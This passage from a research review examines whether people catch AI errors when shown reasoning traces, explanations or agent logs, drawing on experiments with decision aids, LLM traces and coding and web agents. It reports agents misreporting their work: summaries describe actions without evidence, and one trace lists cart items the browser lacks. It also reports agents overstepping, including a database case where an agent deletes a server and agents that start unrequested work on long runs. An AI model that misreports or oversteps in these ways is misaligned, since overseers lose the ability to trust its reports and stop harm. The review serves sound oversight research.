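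Ship navigators did somewhat better. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested how 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. The navigators were professionals working with realistic traffic, which is rare in this field. Even so, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite the experiment when they advise care with transparency in time-critical work.

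### More agreement with good advice, and no more errors caught

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment also shows most clearly how reasons affect a quick decision. Each of the 131 students did 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed little more than how the Recommender had ranked the importance of the three qualities. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle did best on each quality, and bar charts of the calculation. A symbol above a bar meant that the calculation had included a condition such as rain. If the map showed rain on a vehicle's route but the bar had no rain symbol, the Recommender had missed the rain.

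For the students who saw no confidence labels, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report these averages:

| | Few reasons shown | Full reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right (hits) | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong (correct rejections) | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The students who saw confidence labels went from 87% to 91% hits, and from 72% to 73% correct rejections.

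People decided about a second faster with the full display, even though it contained far more information. Showing the reasons therefore added no latency.

They also raised the overall share of right decisions from about 82% to 86.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from students accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. In 100 missions, the students wrongly rejected about 7 good recommendations instead of 11, but they followed about 7 of the 25 bad ones with either display.

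Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions of this kind, explains how people can get better at telling good advice from bad without catching more of the bad. It separates two quantities:

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

A false alarm here means accepting wrong advice. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *d′* measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and *c* measures the person's tendency to accept or reject advice. A negative *c* means a tendency to accept it.

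With the full display, people discriminated better (average *d′* rose from 1.79 to 2.18) but also became more inclined to agree (*c* moved from −0.23 to −0.40). If *c* had not changed, the improvement in *d′* would have raised correct rejections by about six percentage points. The increased tendency to agree cancelled most of that gain.

For people who supervise an agent, this split matters more than the overall score. A higher hit rate means fewer needless interruptions, which saves time and makes approval fatigue less likely. Correct rejections are the interventions that prevent harm, and giving reasons did not make them more frequent.

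The result held across six experiments with the vehicle task, which Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Fuller reasons produced more hits, faster correct decisions, lower workload, more trust and more agreement with the aid, but they did not improve correct rejections. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), more transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from the right advice.

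All of these studies used closely related simulations, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of work. Some experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review did find more correct rejections, which suggests that reasons can help people catch errors, but designers shouldn't count on it.

### Reliable aids get less scrutiny

The most likely explanation for the missing rejections is that people don't use the reasons to check the advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 193 participants an aid that was reliable on 65% of missions, and others one that was reliable on 90%. Everyone saw the calculated scores, and half also saw how the Recommender had reached them.

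The fuller explanation cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. It also stopped people from rejecting good advice from the unreliable aid. But with that explanation, people using the unreliable aid caught 76% of its wrong recommendations, while people using the reliable aid caught 65%. Both groups had the same information on the screen, but those with the reliable aid apparently looked at it less closely. Without eye tracking, it's unclear whether they skipped it or misread it.

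This is Bainbridge's irony again, even though the aid now provides explanations. Checking less makes sense when an aid is usually right, because most checks find nothing. A good coding agent is right on far more than 90% of routine commands, so its supervisor has even less reason to check each one closely. If the pattern continues beyond the range that Gegoff and colleagues tested, explanations will help people detect errors least when errors are rarest.

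### Reasons when time is short

Fuller reasons save a little time when people have 25 seconds or a minute, but they may not make up for having too little time. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle mission. The shorter limit made their use of the aid less accurate and raised their workload. Reasons improved accuracy overall but didn't reduce these effects.

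Twelve seconds is a tight limit for this task. In the later 25-second experiment, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so many people with only 12 seconds would have run out of time for a proper check. A supervisor with eleven seconds to save a database faces a similar limit. She would probably still do better with a good explanation than without one, but it would not restore the accuracy she loses by rushing.

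The form of an explanation also affects speed. Gegoff and colleagues attribute participants' faster decisions to icons and graphs, and note that many other experiments used text, which adds to the load. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, people supervising a robot reported a higher workload when the transparent display gave them more to read. An agent's explanations are almost always text. The time savings in the vehicle task came from displays where a missing symbol is visible at a glance, so a paragraph of reasons would probably save less time.

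When operators will have little time to read an explanation, the system can be explained to them in advance. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, the aid recommended a turn, and the students then had eight seconds to pause and choose a manoeuvre. In an earlier experiment, people had followed the aid 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. This time, the researchers told participants beforehand which factors the aid took into account, including the familiar rule that a ship should pass behind the other vessel. Participants followed the aid more often and steered more safely.

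The comparison is flawed because the aid changed along with the explanation. The earlier aid had not taken the rule into account at all, so some of the improvement may have come from recommendations that looked more sensible to people who knew the rule. Still, an explanation given in advance takes no time during the intervention window, and a developer could learn beforehand that her agent identifies test databases by their names.

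Another idea is to keep the display simple and let people ask for more. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants could call up the full reasons whenever they wanted, with no delay and little added clutter, but they did so on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve people in the first and 21 in the second never asked. Overall, participants' decisions were no more accurate than when the experimenters had fixed the level of detail.

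In the first experiment, some missions were marked as high risk, and a mistake on them cost participants more of their bonus. This had no reliable effect on how often people asked for the reasons, which they did on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult. A command to delete old test data doesn't look difficult, so the developer in the database case is unlikely to press a button to see the reasons, even though the stakes are high. However, students playing for a small bonus may feel risk less than someone who could lose customers.

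### Accurate by design

Every display in these experiments is a processed explanation, even at the highest level of transparency, so none of the experiments tests raw internal state. Designers decided what each display would contain and how to arrange it. The navigators' display was based on interviews and observations with 11 navigators and design workshops with five. The vehicle displays reduced each calculation to a few bars and symbols.

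They also accurately showed how the Recommender had reached its advice, which an AI agent's account of itself may not do. When the Recommender made a mistake, the full display always showed the faulty calculation, and the map and message window beside it held the correct facts. The students were much better placed to catch an error than someone reading a language model's stated reasons, and they still followed more than a quarter of the bad advice.

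Pharmer and colleagues note that some researchers count showing "raw data" as a kind of transparency, meaning the data on which the aid based its advice. In the vehicle task, that would be the map and the fuel figures. The operator could learn about the mission from these, but not what the Recommender did with them. An unselected record of the Recommender's working would instead list every score, weight and adjustment for both vehicles.

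People might catch more errors with an unfiltered record, since no designer would have decided for them what mattered, but they would also need longer to find anything in it. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for fighter pilots: they benefit from seeing the system's information, the reasons for its advice, its next move and its confidence, but a display that shows everything can add to their workload.

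## Do people catch more errors when they can read an AI model's reasoning?

Unlike the Recommender's display in the vehicle task, a language model's reasoning trace is not guaranteed to be accurate, and the reader has to find any mistakes in it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether people can do this for a single answer, which is easier than following an agent through many steps. In most of these experiments, the reasoning made people more willing to accept the answer. It helped them recognise right answers more than it helped them reject wrong ones. People found errors more reliably when researchers rearranged the reasoning for them.

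### More right answers accepted, few wrong ones caught

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used problems too hard for most participants to solve, so that people had to depend on the explanation. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. Each person judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

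Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw R1's full reasoning trace, another model's summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
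| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Seeing the model's reasoning trace made people about 15 percentage points more likely to accept right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Seeing reasons had the same effect in the vehicle task.

Reasoning traces seem to have helped people somewhat in the vehicle task, although Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative. On signal detection measures, people with the trace told right answers from wrong ones better than people with the answer alone (*d′* of 0.57 against 0.16). They did about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides (0.54), but were more inclined to agree (*c* of −0.39 against −0.19), so they accepted more wrong answers. For someone whose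 job is to stop bad actions, the two-sided explanation looks like the better display, although a second model needs time to write it.

These differences are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. A seven-point gap, such as the one between 54% and 47%, could easily be due to chance.

### Full trace or summary?

In a much larger experiment, full traces made people do worse. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, asked 559 people to solve ten logic questions in the style of the US law school admission test, with help from a chatbot that got five of the ten wrong. The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that traces would improve performance.

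| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People shown the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer questions than people shown only the answer, a medium-sized effect (*d* = −0.54), but they estimated their scores as highly as everyone else. Summaries neither helped nor harmed performance, and they raised trust about as much as full traces did.

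In written comments, about 35% of the full-trace group described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the model's. Some people found the trace so long that they asked the chatbot to shorten it.

The full traces may not have caused all of this. GPT-5, which the other two groups used, provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the full traces came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose questions on which both models had the same score, but the models may still have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone has neither problem.

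In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people did slightly better with the trace than with the summary, but the difference was about eight judgements out of 200. Together, the two experiments don't settle whether a trace or a summary is more helpful to people judging an answer.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on each of four kinds of reasoning for questions about how events overlap in time: R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short correct traces that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's traces.

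They then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate five examples on scales from 1 to 5. R1's traces came last on every measure of interpretability. They scored 3.46 for whether readers could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the algorithm's traces. Readers also found them more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65 compared with 2.87 for the summaries. A trace can therefore be hard for a person to follow even when it is excellent material for training a model.

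A text that people rate as helpful may not help them find errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated the one-sided argument as helpful most often (83% of the time) and the raw trace least often (57%). The one-sided argument also led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Much of a supervisor's value comes from her own knowledge. Showing her the agent's reasoning could do harm if it draws her attention away from what she knows.

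Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 752 people who played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both had a candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. In every round, participants decided on their own first, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

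One group saw no reasoning, another saw a brief version with one line of argument leading to the recommendation, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of argument. A model had rewritten both versions from the AI's original reasoning, so neither was a raw trace.

| Rounds with the extra score | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
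| Gain in accuracy over the earlier rounds, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The extra score helped people in all three groups, but those who saw reasoning gained two to three points less from it. This may be partly because reasoning had already slightly improved their decisions in the earlier rounds, when people knew nothing that the AI didn't. The effect is small, but the experiment made it easy to resist. Participants knew exactly what the AI was missing and had already committed to their own answers, while a developer watching an agent often lacks both advantages.

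### Which flaws do readers notice?

Some errors are much easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one scene, in a picture and a short text, with a model's moral judgement and its reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

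People spotted 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. About 16% of those who read sound reasoning also reported an error, so even the 39% probably includes some lucky guesses. Omissions were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined unedited reasoning from six models. The summary in the database case, "cleaning up test data", omits the server, and nothing in the remaining words looks wrong.

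Tone also affected whether readers reported errors. Words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" lowered the odds of a report by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while agreement and trust hardly changed. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

In Sun, Wei and colleagues' *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), 68 people each read six answers to factual questions, with a rationale for each. Half the rationales contained a mistake, though every answer was correct. One rationale put Miami in California but correctly concluded that the city isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. The researchers also added a sentence about the model's confidence to some rationales, which made at least as much difference as a factual error did. People accepted 96% of answers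 when that sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed uncertainty.

In this experiment, accepting the answer was always the right decision, so the results don't show whether people catch wrong answers. The experiment found no significant difference between showing the rationale at once, after a delay or on request, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, it could have missed a modest difference.

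### Rearranging the reasoning

If raw traces are hard to check, a better layout might help without removing anything. In the interviews in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people called traces too long and repetitive, and they lost the connection between premises and conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some people checked the plan, some checked the key assumptions, and some looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

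The main evidence that layout can help comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 125 students each checked ten solutions to school maths problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and students had to decide whether it was correct and, if not, find the faulty step. One group read the reasoning as plain text, while the other three used interactive displays that showed the problem and its key numbers alongside the reasoning and gave each quantity its own colour.

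| Display | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive displays beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time were too small to be reliable. Since the displays changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show whether the colours, the summary of the problem or the step-by-step controls accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy.

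The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing than those for judging whether a solution was correct, because the step is much harder to guess. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group was. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms. The high error rate also made students more suspicious than they would be of an agent that is usually right.

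The paper also reports an identical overall test result for judgement, fault-finding and time, which is probably a copying mistake. The separate comparisons with plain text differ from each other, and they support the two accuracy results.

Adding structure doesn't always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats of GPT-5's reasoning on 50 participants. They planted one error in some of the examples and left the rest correct.

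| Format | False alarms | Found the faulty step | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then the solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then the solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

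People were best at finding errors and raised the fewest false alarms when they read plain reasoning. The plan was the most popular format, but people found barely more than half of its faulty steps. This is discouraging because coding agents often present their work as a plan.

The result is also shaky because each participant looked for errors in only one problem, so the difference between the lowest and highest false-alarm rates depends on a handful of judgements. Participants also saw all six versions of that problem and could use one to check another. The examples averaged about four steps, far shorter than a typical raw trace.

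The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why their findings about structure seem to disagree. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to navigate. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write new text for each format, so the formats also differed in length, wording and detail. A layout that helps readers compare each step with the original problem may be more useful than a plan or template that gives them more to read.

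*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a format in which the model divides its reasoning into self-contained steps. Each step includes its goal, assumptions and partial result, and the reader can click to see which earlier steps it depends on. People rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning, and models solved maths problems equally well with it. The ratings are encouraging, but they don't establish that people find more errors, since people's preferences didn't match their performance in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

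### Why does reasoning persuade people?

Whether people see any reasoning seems to matter more than how much they see. In the most direct test, by Chen, Gao and Liang, people agreed with the AI about equally often whether they read extensive reasoning with three lines of argument or a brief version with one. Fernandes and colleagues likewise found almost the same trust in full traces and summaries. These results are evidence against the suggestion that readers take length as a sign of effort, and effort as a sign of quality.

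Readers may also mistake fluent writing for correct writing. Fernandes and colleagues looked for signs of this in their questionnaires. People who saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and exciting, and the more people felt this way, the more they overestimated their scores. Trust had no clear effect of its own once the analysis accounted for this enjoyment. The result fits this explanation, but enjoyment isn't the same as fluency, and people filled in the questionnaires after the task. A proper test would vary the fluency of the same reasoning and measure the effect.

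The experiments on tone come closer, because they changed the wording but kept the argument the same. Their results for trust differ. Confident wording left trust unchanged in Park and colleagues' experiment, while statements of certainty raised it in Sun and colleagues'. This may be because Sun and colleagues' participants read both certain and hesitant rationales, one after another, which made the contrast obvious, whereas Park and colleagues' participants each saw only one.

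Palod and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people take a sensible-looking process as proof that the answer is right. When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. This fits the explanation, but people may also call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer. Park and colleagues found signs of that. People trusted the model more when they agreed with its verdict (a strong correlation, at 0.82), and those who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error in the reasoning.

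Sun and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test, because it kept the answer fixed and damaged the reasoning. Acceptance fell by only eight points. Many participants may already have known where Miami is, so the same test with unfamiliar questions would be more informative.

### How long did readers have?

Most of these experiments set no time limit, so their results are a poor guide to what people would do with a model's reasoning if they had only a few seconds.

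Few of these studies say much about time. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues timed each solution. Fernandes and colleagues report the length of whole sessions, including questionnaires, which averaged 43 minutes with answers alone, 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries. Lim and colleagues recorded the time for each item but report no results for it. Chen, Gao and Liang made people wait at least five seconds before each decision, to discourage rushing. In their study, the AI's reasoning appeared at 20 words a second, about five times the average reading speed, but people could stay on the screen to finish reading it.

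A deadline would probably hurt people with a full trace most, because they have the most to read. It might also make readers rely more on tone and other surface signs.

The students in Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' experiment needed about a minute to check four to seven steps of school maths, even with the best display. A language model had prepared every display in advance, so that minute doesn't include the time to produce one. The developer in the database case had eleven seconds, so she could use a display like this only if the agent had already stopped to wait for her.

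## How well do people step in when they supervise AI agents?

An agent's mistake can be in any of dozens of steps, and the damage may be done before anyone looks. Few experiments have measured whether people stop a running agent in time. Most experiments instead give people the record of a finished task and ask them to find the mistake. This tests whether people notice errors, but not whether they would have noticed soon enough to intervene.

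### Watching an agent on live websites

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing computer-use agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing as a person would. Forty-eight people supervised the agents live. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved, and some relied on a plan for the task.

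Agents took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but people's success in correcting these actions once they were visible did not improve as much. The choice among the four strategies affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Participants' ratings didn't favour any strategy overall. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the situation.

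A plan probably helps most before the agent starts, when the person has time to read it and remove a bad step. Someone reviewing a plan for booking a hotel can strike out "choose the cheapest non-refundable room". But no plan would include a click on the wrong date, so she has to notice that mistake when it happens, just as someone who hadn't read the plan would. In the database case, too, the plan gave the developer no reason to object.

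Chen and colleagues found in their qualitative analysis that intervention depended both on which controls people had and on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement.

Two other explanations are possible. Reviewing a plan removes the mistakes that are easiest to foresee, so the ones that remain may be harder to spot. And if agents make fewer mistakes, people have fewer chances to correct one, which makes it harder to measure how often people succeed.

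Even so, preventing bad actions is worth a lot. The chance that a task ends in harm is

*P*(harm) = *P*(bad action) × (1 − *P*(rescue))

In a hypothetical case, an agent takes a bad action in 40% of tasks and people rescue half of those tasks, so 20% of all tasks end in harm. A plan that halves the number of bad actions lowers this to 10%, even if people are no better at rescuing. Without a plan, people would have to rescue 75% of the bad tasks to get the same result. A strategy can therefore make agents safer overall while a supervisor still has only a 50% chance of rescuing a task that goes wrong.

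The layout of the screen can also make live supervision harder. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on manipulative websites, with the agent's written plan displayed next to the live browser. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. The nuclear operators who had separate screens for the plant and its automation may have had a similar problem. People in the website study often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, without having worked out what was wrong. This is quick, but it only catches mistakes that look surprising.

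### How often do people interrupt?

Companies that run coding agents can count interruptions directly. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can switch these requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026:

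| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that run without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Work steps that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt one. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The median stretch of work lasts 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a set of notes on the same data. A person reading at average speed gets through about 180 words in that time, enough for a summary and part of a trace. The very longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, past the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge describes. The notes also record that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification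 more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

None of these figures measures how well people step in. An interruption may catch a mistake, but it may also be a false alarm or a change of mind, and nobody counted the mistakes that users let through. If 10% of steps needed an interruption, a rate of 9% could mean that users stopped nearly every bad step or that they stopped only good ones. The rates for new and experienced users aren't directly comparable either, because a new user who refuses a bad command prevents it without interrupting anything.

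For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. When they opened a trace or log, they skimmed it.

Some people noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One developer had learned that after half an hour to an hour, the agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Such signs can show that an agent has strayed from its task, but they come too late to stop a single wrong command. The database agent carried out the deletion 32 seconds after its first word.

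Even developers who caught a problem found it hard to correct the agent during the run, and stopping it was more reliable. One said that giving the agent the right information didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

They put much more effort into preparing for a run. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this is why the developers watched so little, since a small, simple task finishes quickly and a glance at the result seems enough. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so these habits may not be typical of developers today.

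In more recent interviews for *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) spoke to 12 software engineers, product managers and designers who had used coding agents for over a year. Most still reviewed the agent's work after it had finished, but others followed the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. The interviewees also doubted the agents' summaries, which often described actions without evidence that the agents had taken them. They preferred a record of what the agents had done.

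### Three tasks at once

People who leave an agent running have to work out later what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research interface for an agent that can browse the web, write code and handle files.

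Only the first study involved a running agent. Participants gave it three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The screen showed the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent needed their approval before taking irreversible actions.

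Despite all these controls, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Pizza | 1 of 9 |
| Recipes | 5 of 10 |
| Aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

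The one failed pizza order shows how a text record can hide an error. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the trace, which listed all three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

People complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Many wanted to start the agent, do something else and check the work later, but one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

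### Flowchart, citation or specification

In the second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and kept the full trace available next to each one:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* summary was a short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.
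- The *specification* was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

For the aquarium, the specification might list "prices for two adults and two children" as a requirement and "not a Washington resident" as an assumption. The flowchart would show visits to the ticket and membership pages and a calculation.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
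|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows a sensible series of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. For example, the agent can visit the right page and still read the wrong price. Palod and colleagues suspected that people who read reasoning traces make the same error.

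The specification did better, perhaps because it made people compare the answer with what they had asked for. But it left them without context. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary, and took over two minutes longer.

The three designs used different questions, so easier questions could account for part of the difference. Participants also thought aloud as they worked, which makes the times longer than they would be in ordinary use.

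People ranked Magentic-UI's ordinary trace last on average when asked which display they preferred. Eight of them also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, but in that ranking the trace came first because of its detail.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged answers from finished tasks, half of them with this display and half with the trace alone. They had about five minutes for each answer, though the limit wasn't strict.

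| | Trace alone | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the averages in the paper. They show that the checklist didn't help people catch any more errors, and that accuracy improved only because people stopped rejecting two right answers. Students in the vehicle task and readers of DeepSeek R1's traces also improved mostly by accepting more of what was right.

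The checklist's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the trace alone, people who had missed an error were noticeably less confident than people who had accepted a right answer, but with the checklist the two groups were about equally confident. Doubt can prompt a supervisor to look again, and with the checklist it was no longer a sign that they had missed an error.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. They were based on the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. The researchers suggest that seeing a column of ticks could have raised people's confidence.

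All of these differences are uncertain. The confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time saved includes zero. The rise in confidence is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have masked differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday life.

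Even with the better display, people took nearly four minutes to catch an error, far too long for anyone watching the agent carry out the action.

### When the tests pass

Developers often rely on shortcuts instead of reading an agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and found that five relied on the agent's plan, and many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about, including one developer who had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

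Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what happens when passing tests are misleading. They had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a *silent defect*, a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch. In the other two it had a visible failure, where the tests failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants had to pass the tests before handing over the code, but the researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

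Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind. In the first round, they fixed 10 of 36 silent defects, or 28%. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed. In the second round, they fixed 18 of 35, or 51%.

Participants were confident throughout. On tasks with a silent defect, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. They reported a confidence of 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43 failed tasks they rated. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Participants who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

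The researchers also traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

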